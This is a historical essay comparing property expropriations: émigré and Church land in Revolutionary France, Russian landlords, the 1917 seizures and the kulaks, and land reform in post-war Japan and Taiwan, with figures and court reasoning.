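Nobles lost whole estates mainly because they, or their heirs, had left the country. The government seized the émigrés' property in the spring of 1792 and decided that July to sell it. By April 1793, emigration was a crime punished by banishment and civil death (the loss of all legal rights), so an émigré's property belonged to the Republic. The rules also cancelled any gifts émigrés had made since 14 July 1789. The government soon applied the same rules to priests who refused the oath and to people condemned to death.

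Bodinier says the seizures conflicted with most revolutionaries' belief in property. The seizures went ahead as the war got worse, some émigrés fought for the enemy, and rebels rose in the provinces. The sales were meant partly to raise money, but mainly to punish.

In the Eure, the department Bodinier studied, the lists of émigrés and condemned people contain 390 property owners. About three-quarters of the émigrés were nobles, and between a third and a half of the department's noble families had at least one member who left. More than 150 were soldiers, nearly all of them officers. Army service is a public function, but these men lost their estates because they had left, and in many cases because they were now serving the other side.

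The department's two greatest lords, the Dukes of Bouillon and Penthièvre, together owned about 35,000 hectares there, mostly forest. Both stayed in France, and the government left their estates alone while they lived. It confiscated the estates after they died because their heirs had emigrated. A government looking for idle owners, or simply for the most valuable land, would have had no reason to wait.

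Nobles who emigrated could lose their property even if they did useful work. Some noble ironmasters and glassmakers in the department of the Eure emigrated, and the émigré property that the state sold there included the forges at La Ferrière-sur-Risle. Other noble ironmasters stayed and did well. Members of the Levacher family, who had become nobles after making their money in iron, bought more than 400 hectares of Church land. Agis de Saint-Denis, a noble who ran a forge and a paper mill, bought back about thirty hectares that had belonged to his émigré brother. These examples show that not all nobles were idle, but evidence from one department cannot establish how common such nobles were across France.

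A noble could also be idle and keep everything. Louis XVI had exiled the former chancellor, Maupeou, to his château near Les Andelys. Maupeou held no office, but he stayed in France and became the largest buyer of Church land in the department, with 1,460 hectares.

In December 1793 the government also seized the property of émigrés' parents, and from April 1795 it could claim an émigré's share of an inheritance while the parents were still alive. This helped some families, because if one of several heirs had emigrated, the others could buy the whole estate and pay the Republic only for the émigré's share. The Ducasse estate, a château with 305 hectares, sold for 235,736 livres, but the buyer, who was one of the heirs, paid the state only for the émigré's sixteenth.

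The table gives Bodinier's figures for the Eure. He counts Napoleon as a noble because the emperor bought an estate there for Josephine.

| Noble land in the Eure | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Owned before the Revolution | At least 125,000 |
| Sold by the state as émigré property | About 23,000 |
| Still lost after families bought land back | Just under 16,000 |
| Gained by buying Church land | About 7,100 |
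| Gained by buying other nobles' confiscated land | About 1,300 |
| Net loss | About 7,500 |

Nobles in the Eure lost only about 6 per cent of their land overall. The state had confiscated about 80,000 hectares in the department but sold less than a third of it. It returned much of the rest after Napoleon's government pardoned the émigrés, and the restored monarchy gave back the forests. But some families lost heavily, since most of those whose land the state sold recovered none of it. The 6 per cent figure also excludes feudal dues, which had been an important part of many nobles' income.

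Families elsewhere used similar methods. Bonnet (1988), in *La vente des biens nationaux dans les Bouches-du-Rhône*, finds that leading citizens who lost property in that southern department often got it back through relatives.

### Who bought the land, and what happened to farming

Luna gives Bodinier and Teyssier's national estimates as 5.24 per cent of French territory for Church land and 3.20 per cent for émigré land. Finley and colleagues cite the same book for higher figures, about 6.5 and 3.5 per cent. Forests may explain the difference, because Luna says including them could raise the combined total to 10 per cent. The estimates are based on local studies covering 40 per cent of France for Church land and 26 per cent for émigré land. On either set of figures, about nine-tenths of the country was never sold.

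The state auctioned most of the land, which favoured people with money. Tocqueville found from the sale records that most buyers already owned land. Nationally, prosperous townspeople bought more land than peasants did, although there were often as many peasant buyers. In the southern district of Limoux, 41 rich townsmen bought more than half of the Church land sold, while 170 peasants bought about 15 per cent. Farm labourers bought almost no land anywhere.

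In the Eure, town-dwellers bought about 60 per cent of everything sold, and the fields many peasants worked simply passed to a different owner. The sales were a poor way to get rid of idle landlords, if that had been the aim.

Finley and colleagues examined whether farming improved after the sales of Church land. They had records for 194 of France's 534 districts. The state had taken about 6 per cent of the land in the average district, and 40 per cent in one district. They compared these shares with wheat yields in 1841, allowing for the suitability of the soil and climate, access to markets in 1789, and differences between twelve regions.

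They found that wheat yields were about 9 per cent higher in districts where the state had taken an extra 10 percentage points of the land. In 1852 these districts also left about 4 percentage points less of their arable land fallow and had more makers of drainage pipes nearby, which suggests that landowners were investing more. The difference in yields had disappeared by 1875. Its apparent return in the twentieth century is due to two unusual districts, around Cambrai and Arles.

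Finley and colleagues argue that the sales gave these districts a head start. Before the Revolution, several people often had rights over the same field, and the Church needed permission to sell its land. When the archbishop of Aix wanted to sell half his properties in 1782, he had to apply to the courts. The auctions removed these obstacles at once, while landowners elsewhere took decades to overcome them. Districts with more sales also tended to have larger farms in 1862, so the gains don't seem to have come from dividing the land more equally.

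The main weakness is that no national farm survey exists from before 1841. The Church might have owned the best land all along, and yields there would then have been higher even without the sales. To address this, the researchers used each district's distance from the nearest bishop's seat. Almost all these seats dated from before 1200, and medieval bishops had protected Church land from local lords, so districts near a seat still had more Church land in 1789. If closeness to a seat had no other effect on later farming, it can help isolate the effect of the sales.

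This method gives a much larger effect on yields, about 50 per cent for the same 10 points of land. That is hard to believe, and distance from a bishop only weakly predicts the amount of Church land after adjusting for regional differences. When the researchers made the same adjustment and used only bishops' seats in small towns, they could no longer distinguish the effect on yields from zero. The 9 per cent estimate is more plausible, but it is a correlation that better land could partly explain.

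Even if the sales raised yields, that would not prove that the clergy had been lazy. Finley and colleagues describe many of them as sensible managers whom the law prevented from investing well. One priest, François Rozier, wrote a botany textbook that won prizes from two agricultural societies. Even a hard-working archbishop needed permission to sell a field, while the next owner of his land could sell it freely. By the removal test, the Church might count as worse than idle, since output was higher after its removal, but much of the fault would lie with the rules attached to its land.

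Confiscating émigré land seems to have had a different effect. Finley and colleagues report that Franck and Michalopoulos (2017) found that emigration led to a more equal distribution of land, which reduced farm productivity at first but encouraged education in the long run. So the economic results of a confiscation depended heavily on who received the land, and are weak evidence of whether its former owner had been useful.

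### The indemnity of 1825

The monarchy returned in 1814 but did not cancel the sales of confiscated land. Bodinier thinks cancelling them would have caused an uprising, because people of every political opinion had bought the land, including some of the king's firmest supporters. Instead, a law of 1825, known as the émigrés' billion, gave people whose land the state had sold a perpetual annuity of 3 per cent of its assessed value.

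In the Eure, the indemnity came to just over 13 million francs in capital. Officials seem to have valued the land fairly, but they subtracted any debts revolutionary governments had paid on an émigré's behalf. Half the claimants received annuities of no more than a few hundred francs, and one received 16 francs a year. The indemnity did not cover lost furniture, silver or rent.

The long wait also reduced what the payment was worth. Suppose the state sold an estate worth 100 in 1794 and paid the owner 100 in 1825, with prices unchanged. If the owner could have earned 3 per cent a year in the meantime, that payment would have been worth only about 40 to him in 1794.

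The Church, by contrast, never received an indemnity, though it had run parishes, schools and hospitals. It had accepted the loss of its land in the Concordat, an 1801 agreement between France and the Pope. The Revolution had treated the nobles as traitors, yet they were paid. Luna argues that this was because they had regained political power and used it to obtain the law. Oddly, the state had turned the nobles who never got their estates back from landowners, who might at least have managed their farms, into people who lived on a government annuity.

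### Idleness, debt and disloyalty compared

No single reason explains all these losses. The table compares what each would predict for the main groups.

| Group | Idle? | Could its property help pay the debts? | Disloyal? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplative orders | Yes, to their critics | Yes | Not the reason in 1789 | Lost their land and were suppressed |
| Teaching congregations | No | Yes | Suspected by 1792 | Dissolved in 1792 |
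| Lords who collected dues | Yes, as collectors | No | Some were | Lost the dues |
| Nobles who stayed | Some were | Yes | Mostly not | Usually kept their estates |
| Nobles who emigrated | Some were | Yes | Yes, by law | Many lost their estates |

The nobles who stayed in France are the strongest evidence against idleness as the main reason for taking land. Many of them were idle, and their estates would have been worth a great deal to a bankrupt government, yet they usually kept their land. The difference between them and the émigrés, whose land was confiscated, was political.

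Debt explains why the Assembly wanted land in 1789, but not why the deputies took the Church's rather than the nobles'. In the Eure, the clergy owned about 7.5 per cent of the land and the nobles at least a fifth. One likely reason is that the Church held its property as an institution. Taking an abbey's fields didn't disinherit anyone's children, so private owners could tell themselves that their own estates were different.

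Bodinier says that nobles had no scruples about buying Church land, and some of the richest bought a great deal of it in 1791. Assadi would instead expect the seizure of one group's property to alarm the others. Selling Church land gave the government practice in selling confiscated estates, and less than three years later it was selling those of émigrés in much the same way, by local auction with payment in instalments.

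Disloyalty best explains the émigré confiscations, although the government stretched the idea considerably when it seized the property of émigrés' parents. Idleness may still have contributed indirectly. Some nobles left to fight the Revolution or to follow the court abroad, but others left out of fear, partly of the hatred that Tocqueville describes. If fear of the peasants drove many of them out, the loss of their old functions helped turn them into émigrés, even though the law punished them only for leaving.

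## Whether being productive would have saved owners: Russia, 1861–1930

French nobles who stayed in France usually kept their estates, whether or not they did anything useful. Russian landlords lost theirs wherever the Bolsheviks ruled after October 1917, and by the early 1930s the state had also taken factories, grain and the farms of successful peasants. Many of the landlords had managed their own estates and run local schools and medical services, so their fate helps show how much useful work protects owners when the state stops defending them.

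### Half the land sold before the revolution

In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs, peasants legally bound to private estates, and began a process that made landlords give up part of their land. Landlords chose which fields to surrender and could keep at least a third of their land, along with the forests and meadows that peasants needed for firewood and grazing. Peasants usually received their fields through the commune, a village body that could redistribute plots among households and was collectively responsible for paying for the land.

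Officials set the price at the sum that would yield the peasants' yearly dues at 6 per cent interest, so dues of 6 roubles a year meant a price of 100. The state typically lent the commune the money for 49 years and paid the landlord in bonds and certificates, but a landlord who had forced the deal on his peasants received at most 80 of the 100. The state also deducted landlords' mortgage debts, which took at least 320 million of the roughly 860 million roubles it lent. Some landlords still did well from the reform. In provinces such as Moscow, serfs had paid their dues partly from wages earned away from the land, so the price probably exceeded what the fields were worth for farming.

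After emancipation, nobles sold much of the land they had kept. Olga Crisp reports in *Management of Agricultural Estates in Tsarist Russia* (1978) that nobles' holdings in 47 provinces of European Russia fell from about 95 million hectares in 1862 to 47 million in 1911. Peasants bought more land than they sold, and their share of privately owned land rose from 6 per cent in 1877 to 30 per cent in 1911.

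Even before the revolution, many of the nobles who contributed least were selling their land. Sales were fastest where farming was hardest. Between 1860 and 1895, nobles' holdings shrank by 48 per cent in Moscow province and by 84 per cent in Olonets, in the northern forests. Many landlords in the provinces around Moscow had lived on money their serfs earned in other trades and had never run a farm. In Samara, on the Volga, most of the nobles, many of them absentees, sold out after the crop failures of the 1870s. But in the fertile provinces of central Russia, where estates had long grown grain for the market, nobles lost no more than 1 per cent of their land a year.

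Nobles who sold land were not always failing. The average price of land in 1901 was four and a half times what it had been in the decade after emancipation. If noble land rose in line with this average, the half of their land that nobles still owned in 1911 was worth more than twice as many roubles as all of it had been in the 1860s. Some sellers bought industrial shares, town property or foreign securities, much as the English gentry did. But nobles could also borrow against rising land values, and mortgage debt on private land grew from 28 million roubles in the late 1860s to more than 3,300 million by 1913.

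### Landlords who farmed and governed

Many of the remaining landlords were largely idle by the removal test. After emancipation, many tried to farm with hired workers and their own equipment but lost money. They went back to having peasants cultivate the estate with the peasants' own animals and tools in return for grazing or firewood. According to *The Politics of Rural Russia 1905–1914*, a collection of essays on the landed nobility, the large majority still relied on such labour services or on short leases in the early twentieth century.

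But the estates were not simply stagnating. Crisp's figures show that cereal output on private land rose by 26 per cent between the 1860s and the 1870s. They imply, by subtraction, a rise of only about 8 per cent on the land that peasants held through emancipation. These figures measure total output, not yield, so private owners may just have ploughed more land. Still, scattered evidence suggests that many medium-sized estates farmed most of their land directly and had a large share of the improved implements. Mortgage debt and the stock of farm machinery both rose by about half between 1907 and 1913, so landlords may have borrowed partly to invest.

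Fear of losing the land also discouraged investment. Crisp describes violent unrest in 1902 and 1905, courts that often sided with peasants, and a growing belief that estates were a reserve of land for enlarging peasant farms. Suppose drains cost 100 and bring in 10 a year for twenty years. An owner who felt secure would expect to get back 200. If he thought he had a 15 per cent chance of losing the estate each year, he could expect only about 54, even ignoring interest, and would leave the field undrained. Some landlords may therefore have become idle because they expected expropriation, which reverses the order Tawney described.

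Unlike Tocqueville's French lords, Russian landlords still governed the countryside. *The Russian Landed Nobility and the System of the Third of June* estimates that the men of about 30,000 noble families effectively ruled it through local councils, called zemstvos, and through their control over the peasants who worked or leased their land. The zemstvos employed teachers, doctors and agricultural advisers. Landowners paid their own travel costs to attend, so those who came usually had some commitment to public service.

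The landowners' hold on the central state was much weaker. Roberta Manning, in *Zemstvo and Revolution*, notes that by 1897 only 30 per cent of civil officials were nobles by birth. By 1905 two-thirds of the highest officials owned less than about 110 hectares, too little for a serious farm in Russia. In Albertus's terms, an elite split was opening between the landowners and the officials they relied on for protection.

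### The burnings of 1905–07 and Stolypin's reform

In late 1905, after Russia lost a war with Japan and revolution broke out in the towns, peasants attacked estates across a wide belt from Kursk and Chernigov to the Volga. They burned buildings to drive the landlords out and stop them coming back. They also invaded the meadows and forests that landlords had kept in 1861. Manning says that peasants killed few nobles, if any, that year. But many nobles fled, and between 1906 and 1908 nobles sold 10 per cent of their remaining land in a panic. Crisp adds that peasants exploited landlords' insecurity to make them leave.

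These attacks came when more nobles than before were running their estates day to day, and many of the worst-hit provinces were in the fertile region where commercial farming was well established. Doing useful work had not made the peasants much friendlier to the landlords. In the north, where so many nobles had sold their land, peasants had fewer landlords to attack.

The zemstvos had demanded a national parliament, and some noble liberals were willing to give up part of the nobles' land, which they called "a small price to pay" for political liberty. Most landowners refused and turned against the liberals. They blamed the zemstvos' own employees for the unrest and cut the services that had made them useful to their neighbours. The Tula zemstvo made some of the most drastic cuts in the country but allocated 25,000 roubles for armed guards to protect estates. The Kharkov zemstvo dismissed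 eight of the province's eleven zemstvo doctors just after a cholera scare.

The first two parliaments, or Dumas, wanted to expropriate private land, and the government dissolved both. In June 1907 it changed the electoral law to favour the landed nobility, who could then block legislation more effectively than at any time since the late eighteenth century. The state had also put down the peasant revolt by force. Despite the split between officials and landowners, the Tsar still needed the nobles' support, so their property was fairly safe as long as he could protect it.

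The prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, also tried to create a class of independent peasant owners. A decree of 9 November 1906 let households claim their share of communal land as private property, and local commissions helped peasants exchange scattered strips for a single farm. Critics described in *Overview of the Reforms* saw the reforms as an attempt to destroy the commune against the wishes of nearly all peasants, while supporters thought the government had only given peasants new choices.

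If Stolypin's reform had worked quickly enough, it might have protected Russian landlords by giving many more peasants farms of their own and so a reason to defend property, as sales of farms to tenants did in Britain. But a peasant with his own farm could still want the landlord's meadow. Millions of others remained in communes, where a household gained little security from its neighbours' respect for private title.

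### How peasants took the land in 1917

The Tsar abdicated in March 1917, and the new Provisional Government put off the land question until an elected Constituent Assembly could meet. According to the Marxist writer Tony Cliff, peasants began occupying vacant land at the end of March, then took hay they had cut for the landlords, and later the landlords' equipment. Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the October revolution and later wrote its history, quotes an April telegram in which a village in Tambov province demanded that the government ban sales of landlords' land and threatened bloodshed if it refused. Many landlords had sold their land since 1861, and such a ban would have stopped others from selling before they lost everything.

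Peasants also cut off the estates' labour. The war had taken so many men that landlords depended on prisoners of war, refugees and hired workers. Trotsky reports that peasants in Kursk province removed the prisoners from the estates and locked some in the local jail. Elsewhere they drove off hired workers or forced landlords to rent out fields. A landlord who lived entirely on rent needed no workers, so losing them did most harm to landlords who ran their own farms. Without labour, an estate's fields could soon lie vacant, and vacant fields were among the first things peasants took.

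In 1905 the Tsar could send soldiers, but in 1917 the army was falling apart, and many soldiers left it and went home to their villages. The Bolsheviks, a revolutionary party with little following in the countryside, seized power in the capital that October. They had preferred to transfer land to the state and had not called on peasants to seize it, but they had not actively opposed the seizures. *The Peasant Revolution*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, recounts that Lenin saw a chance to win peasant support. On 26 October the Congress of Soviets passed his Decree on Land, which abolished landlords' property without payment and put their estates under the control of local land committees.

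The decree legalized the land seizures peasants had already begun. It also fits Albertus's theory, since the new rulers owed landlords nothing and could use the landlords' land to gain supporters. But the first seizures happened before any such rulers held power, when the old state could no longer stop them.

The peasants gained less land than they may have hoped. Private landowners had held only about 13 per cent of the arable land and sown about 7 per cent of the crops. Where peasants seized fields they already rented and worked with their own tools, the landlord lost the rent, but the harvest did not have to fall. Seizing an estate that used its own machinery and hired workers was more likely to reduce output, at least until someone else could run it.

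### Where the unrest was worst

Two counts of rural disturbances in 1917 cover the fifty provinces of European Russia. The Provisional Government compiled one for March to September, mainly from reports by its local officials and by the victims. The historian Aleksandr Maliavskii later used regional studies and archives to add incidents and extend the count to October. His average rate is about three times the government's, so official reports probably missed many incidents.

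In both counts, provinces with more fertile soil and provinces where more of the rural population had been serfs in 1858 tended to have more unrest per head. In the government's figures, a province one standard deviation above average on either measure had about a third of a standard deviation more disturbances, after adjusting for German occupation and the tendency of neighbouring provinces to resemble each other. Most other versions of the calculation give similar results, though each factor is not statistically significant in one of them.

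During the unrest, peasants seized whole estates more often where the soil was good. Where serfdom had been common, they more often took meadows, forests, tools and crops, or drove away workers and stopped landlords from cutting timber.

Peasants had more to gain by taking fertile land because it was more valuable and mattered more to their livelihoods. Private owners in the fertile centre had also produced about a third of the region's cereals in the 1870s, a larger share than in most of the country. A productive estate could therefore be a more attractive target, even if peasants had no grievance against its owner. Similarly, Peru's government began its expropriations with the profitable sugar estates.

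The link with serfdom suggests that older grievances also mattered. In 1861 landlords had often kept the best land, and their fields lay among the peasants' own, which led to constant disputes over access and rent. The manor house also reminded former serfs' families of who had once controlled them. Peasants who had belonged to the state had no single landlord to blame, and they more often waited for a reform. Some attackers mutilated bodies and desecrated graves, which would not have gained them any land.

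This partly supports Tocqueville, because peasants turned on people they could identify as their exploiters. But these landlords had not given up governing. Where serfdom had been most common, their power over peasants had gone much further than collecting rent, and resentment of that power seems to have outlasted it by more than half a century.

### Whether good farmers were spared

Neither count records how well each owner managed the estate, so the counts cannot show whether peasants attacked careful farmers less often than absentee neighbours in the same district. Some villages may well have spared landlords they liked. But peasants took estates most often where farming was most productive, and their attacks on hired labour hit working farms. We would not expect this pattern if competence had strongly protected owners.

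The Decree on Land kept good farms from being divided, but still took them from their owners. Under the peasant instructions attached to it, orchards, nurseries and other land under scientific cultivation were to stay undivided as model farms, run by the state or local communities. The instructions also banned hired labour. A landlord who had built up an efficient estate lost his property just as one who had invested nothing did, though his estate might survive intact under someone else's control.

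The commune's strength after 1917 suggests that many of Stolypin's independent farms did not last, although the farmers were peasants, many worked their own land, and the decree protected ordinary peasants from confiscation. *Statistics on the Russian Land Commune, 1905-1917* describes the commune as still vigorous after 1917 and questions the usual figures for how many households had left it. A household that left took land its neighbours might otherwise have shared, so they had a reason to want it back however well the household farmed.

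### From landlords to factories and grain

The seizures soon spread to people who were not landlords. In 1918 the Bolsheviks nationalised large-scale industry without compensation, taking property from manufacturers who managed their own firms as well as from passive shareholders. Under War Communism, which lasted until 1921, officials also requisitioned peasants' produce and tried to eliminate private trade. In its 1919 programme, the party made the eventual abolition of money a goal.

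The grain requisitions fit well with Assadi's explanation of the economic collapse of these years. Suppose a household harvests 100 sacks, eats 70 and sells 30. If officials take the 30 without payment, the household has little reason to grow them the following year. Its harvest could fall to 70 even if nobody fought nearby or touched its land. If officials then took 10 of those 70 sacks, the household would go hungry.

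War Communism was only one cause of the fall in output between 1917 and 1921, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to expropriation. The First World War had taken men and horses from the farms before the Bolsheviks came to power. The civil war then cut cities off from the regions that supplied their grain and fuel, and armies on both sides seized food. Factories without coal would have closed under any owner. The government requisitioned food partly because it had to feed its soldiers while prices were soaring and towns had few goods to offer peasants in exchange.

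The effect on production also depends on what kind of property is taken. Peasants who expected to lose their crops had less reason to sow, while those who stopped paying rent had at least as much reason as before. War Communism is therefore good evidence that taking what people produce discourages production, but much weaker evidence that dispossessing idle landlords does.

By early 1921 the Bolsheviks had won most of the civil war, but peasant revolts continued, and in March the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled. Lenin replaced requisitions with a tax in kind and let peasants sell whatever they had left. The government also allowed small private businesses but kept the banks and most large industry. Farming began to recover after the famine of 1921–22. Peace also helped, so the recovery isn't a measure of how much damage the requisitions had done.

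The retreat did not help the landlords. The government gave peasants more secure use of what they produced but returned no estates, and the economy could recover without its old owners. This counts against Assadi's argument, because it suggests that rulers can take everything from idle owners and still restore some confidence among people who work. Filan feared that AIs might draw a similar line between producers and non-producers.

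### The expropriation of the kulaks

That line did not protect productive peasants for long. From 1930 Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms and set out to eliminate the "kulaks", the better-off peasants, as a class. It took their land, houses, animals and tools, and deported many families to remote regions. Lenin had seen kulaks as a class growing under Stolypin's reforms, according to *The Russian Landed Nobility and the System of the Third of June*. Kulaks now came under suspicion for the same things that had made them useful, such as keeping more animals or owning a mill.

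Officials had no clear way to tell kulaks from other peasants. A peasant could count as a kulak for hiring a worker, lending out machinery or simply opposing the collective farm. Poorer peasants therefore had reason to fear they would be next, and many slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. This is close to the reaction Assadi predicts, but it came too late to make the government stop.

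Expropriation spread from landlords to factory owners and then to peasants who had probably welcomed the end of the landlords. This sequence does not show that each seizure caused the next. The Bolsheviks opposed most private ownership before they took power, and they paused expropriation in 1921 because they needed food and political peace. Given their beliefs and the lack of any court or parliament able to restrain them, they might have expropriated factory owners and peasants even if the landlords had sold every hectare before 1917.

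The danger of setting a precedent did not hold the peasants back in 1917 either. They wanted the land, many of them thought it was rightly theirs, and few could have guessed that the government that had just given it to them would take it away thirteen years later. Assadi's argument requires potential victims to see in advance that expropriating others could lead to their own expropriation. Russian peasants had good reason to think they were different from the landlords, because they worked the land themselves.

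## Whether one class can be expropriated without ruining property for all: East Asia

After the Second World War, the governments of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea forced landlords to give up much of the land they rented out, often for a small fraction of its value. Unlike the Bolsheviks, they let the farmers who received the land keep it, and they left most other owners alone. These cases are a good test of Assadi's claim that robbing one group makes the rest fear they will be next.

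### The samurai lose their stipends

Japan had already dispossessed one privileged class without attacking the others. The samurai, its hereditary warriors, had long lived on stipends from their lords, and after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 the new central government took over the payments. It also conscripted an army, which left most samurai with an income but no military duties. In 1876 it forced them to exchange their stipends for interest-bearing bonds.

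A bond could cut a samurai's income sharply even if the state never missed a payment. If the government replaced a stipend of 100 a year with a bond for 800 at 6 per cent, the samurai would receive 48 a year, and inflation could then reduce what the 48 would buy.

Ending the samurai's stipends fits the functional view better than seizing the émigrés' estates did, because the samurai lost their duties before their income. It fits Albertus's theory less well, since many of the ministers who ended the stipends were samurai, though they had official salaries to live on. Some samurai rebelled, most seriously in Satsuma in 1877, and the government's conscripts defeated them.

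The abolition of samurai stipends gave landowners little reason to feel threatened. A stipend was a claim on the treasury, and the same government was issuing title deeds for land. Landlords prospered for decades afterwards and lost their estates only under the American occupation.

### Japan's forced sale of rented land

According to *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson, 1951), about 70 per cent of Japanese farmers rented some or all of their land before the post-war reform, and rents took 50 to 70 per cent of the crop. Williamson had been deputy chief of the agriculture division in the American-led occupation, so he was describing a programme his own office supervised. General Douglas MacArthur, the occupation's commander, ordered the Japanese government to reform farming in December 1945, and parliament passed the main law in October 1946.

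The law made owners sell any farmland above certain limits to the government, which resold it, mostly to the tenants who were already farming it. The limits varied locally around these averages:

| Owner | Land the owner could keep |
|---|---|
| Absentee landlord | None of the rented land |
| Resident landlord | About one hectare of rented land, or four in Hokkaido |
| Owner who farmed the land | About three hectares, or twelve in Hokkaido, and more if the family could reasonably work it |
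| Company | Only land that directly served its main business |

Ouchi explains in *The Japanese Land Reform* that an absentee was anyone who lived outside the city, town or village where the land lay. A landlord could lose everything he rented out because he lived in the next village. Residents could keep a hectare of rented land even if they had never improved it, but absentees could keep none, even if they had paid for drainage. An owner who farmed his land with hired workers might also have to sell whatever his family couldn't manage.

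More than 11,000 elected local commissions ran the programme. At first each had five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers. By the second general election in August 1949, so many tenants had become owners that the government changed the membership to two tenants, two landlords and six others, mainly owner-farmers. The people who had gained from the reform now controlled its local administration and had no reason to want another redistribution.

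By July 1950 the government had bought about 1.9 million hectares of cultivated land and resold nearly all of it. Tenants farmed 11 per cent of the cultivated area, down from 46 per cent. The remaining tenants paid rent in cash, capped at 25 per cent of the crop on irrigated rice land and 15 per cent on upland fields.

### What the landlords received

The Supreme Court of Japan set out the official price calculation in a 1953 ruling. Officials started with a tenth of a hectare of average rice land, which yielded about 300 kilograms a year. They valued the crop and by-products at 248.75 yen, then subtracted 212.37 yen for production costs and 8.50 for the farmer's profit. That left 27.88 yen as the return from owning the land. They divided this by 3.68 per cent, the yield on government bonds, to find how much capital would produce the same income:

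$$\frac{27.88}{0.0368} \approx 758 \text{ yen}$$

Officials made a separate calculation for a landlord. His standard rent was 39 per cent of the crop, or 117 kilograms, which they valued at 42.90 yen. After 6.89 yen in charges on the land, he kept 36.01 yen, which gave a price of about 979 yen. The government paid him the first price plus a bonus of 220 yen to make up the difference. But Williamson says the bonus covered only as much land as the owner was allowed to keep, so large landlords received the lower price for most of what they sold.

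In this calculation, the officials valued the landlord's rice at 55 yen per 150 kilograms, when the state was paying farmers 150 yen for the same quantity. At the farmers' price, his rent would have been worth 117 yen and his land about 2,990 yen. Price controls had removed about two-thirds of the land's value to him before the government bought any of it.

Inflation then destroyed most of the payment. Landlords received bonds lasting 24 years, with interest of 3.66 per cent. Between November 1946 and November 1949, the official price of a 60-kilogram bale of rice rose from 220 yen to 1,747. Suppose a landlord sold his land for a 1,000-yen bond in November 1946, and the state redeemed it in full three years later. If his land was worth the official price on the day he sold it, his real compensation ratio, leaving out interest, was

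$$R = \frac{220}{1747} \approx 0.13$$

Three years' interest would have added about 110 yen, which was losing value in the same way.

Even this ratio is probably too high, because the government had fixed land prices using the rice price of late 1945, when a bale was worth only 60 yen. If the land had kept its value in rice until the sale, the ratio would be 60/1747, or about 0.03. Williamson says the official price was roughly the market price in 1946, but the state was also controlling the land market, so we can't be sure what buyers would have paid in a free one.

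Ouchi concludes that landlords lost their property virtually without compensation. He calculates that by 1950 the official price of average rice land was only about 5 per cent of the value of what it produced in a year. Tenants were allowed 24 years to pay for their land, but at that price they could pay within a year.

Landlords asked for higher prices, but the government refused. According to Williamson, officials thought that raising prices would lead sellers to hold out for still more, be unfair to those who had already sold, and add to inflation. In September 1950, with the transfers nearly finished, the government removed the price controls and planned to offer about seven times the old price for any unsold land.

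Some landlords had forests, which the reform didn't touch, or money in other businesses. Many were well educated and found work in village offices, farm cooperatives or the professions. Others took back fields from their tenants, legally or illegally, and farmed them. But Ouchi also reports that a few became destitute and that the class as a whole lost its position in the villages.

### The ruling of 1953

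Many landlords sued. In the case that reached the Supreme Court, the state had ordered the purchase of an upland field in November 1947, and the owner argued that the payment should reflect prices at that time. The constitution promised "just compensation" for property taken for public use, which the majority held to mean a reasonable sum in the economic conditions of the time, not necessarily the market price.

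In the judges' view, farmland hardly had a market price by then. Since 1938 the state had restricted sales and changes of use, frozen rents, made them payable in money and fixed the price of land. The majority treated these controls as lawful changes to what owning farmland meant, so the landlord could claim compensation only for the much weaker right he had left. This reasoning should worry any owner, because a government that wants to buy property cheaply can first regulate away most of its value.

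The landlord also pointed out that the state had raised the price of rice several times without raising the price of land. The majority replied that higher rice prices were meant to cover farmers' rising costs, and that a landlord had no direct connection with production. His idleness therefore helped justify paying him so little, though it was not the legal test for taking his land.

Justice Kuriyama agreed with the result but went further. He wrote that owners of capital can dominate the many people who have none, so property carries social obligations that affect how much compensation its owners are due. He also thought that a state nationalising an industry could compulsorily buy individuals' shares at a standard price, which gave shareholders as well as landowners reason to worry.

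Four judges disagreed. Justice Mano argued that just compensation meant the full value of each field, and that taxpayers as a whole should bear the cost of a reform made for everyone's benefit. Justices Inoue and Iwamatsu called the purchases revolutionary and said that landlords had submitted only because the occupation left them no choice. They feared that parliament could now repeat such purchases in the name of the constitution, a concern similar to Assadi's about the precedent any seizure sets.

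The fear was reasonable, because the judges had identified a real weakness in the legal protection of property, but no comparable mass purchase followed. Rulers still needed a motive to exploit that weakness, and by 1953 the villages were full of new owners who would have resisted.

### Rent cuts, sugar land and company shares in Taiwan

Taiwan's rulers had few ties to its landlords. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist Party took control of the island from Japan in 1945 and crushed a local uprising in 1947. In 1949 the Communists drove the Nationalists from the Chinese mainland, and about a million soldiers and refugees fled to Taiwan. According to *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024), Nationalist leaders recognised that they had lost the mainland largely because they had lost the peasants' support. They now needed supporters in Taiwan, and they could reward tenants at the expense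 of landlords they did not depend on.

They carried out the reform in three stages.

1. In 1949 they capped rents at 37.5 per cent of the annual yield. A household survey the year before had found an average of 56.8 per cent. Leases had to be in writing and last at least six years.
2. From 1951 they sold public land to tenants. Most of it had belonged to Japanese owners, mainly four sugar corporations, whose land the state had confiscated. Buyers paid 2.5 times the annual yield, in produce, over ten years.
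3. In 1953 they made landlords give up holdings above about three hectares of average rice land, or six of dry land, and transferred the excess to the tenants who farmed it.

The rent cap had already expropriated part of the landlords' income. On a field yielding 100 sacks, a landlord who had collected 56.8 could now collect 37.5, a loss of about a third. Taiwan Today, a government magazine, reports that land prices fell and owners began to sell farmland and invest in other businesses.

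In the third stage, landlords received either land bonds or shares in state-owned industrial companies. The bonds were claims on future harvests, so inflation threatened them less than it had the Japanese bonds, which promised a fixed number of yen. The shares were meant to turn landlords into industrial investors, who could lose money if the government attacked private business.

It is unclear how many landlords made that change. Taiwan Today, a government magazine, claims that most became merchants and industrialists. Its example is Hung Yuan of Tainan, who sold 30 hectares, opened a shop and said that textiles were more profitable than land, but its editors had good reason to choose a contented landlord. Kim and Wang describe both forms of payment as undervalued and say that local elites soon acquired the shares. They cite research showing that the families who had been powerful before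 the war, not the compensated landlords, dominated the companies' boards after 1954.

The limits also protected small owners less than they appeared to. In 1950 at least 84 per cent of holdings were smaller than two hectares, so most owners could see they were well below the threshold. But relatives, religious groups and other bodies owned much of Taiwan's land jointly. Kim and Wang report that roughly 97,000 of the 139,000 hectares transferred in the third stage came from about 87,000 joint owners, an average of little more than a hectare each, so many of those who lost land were not large landlords.

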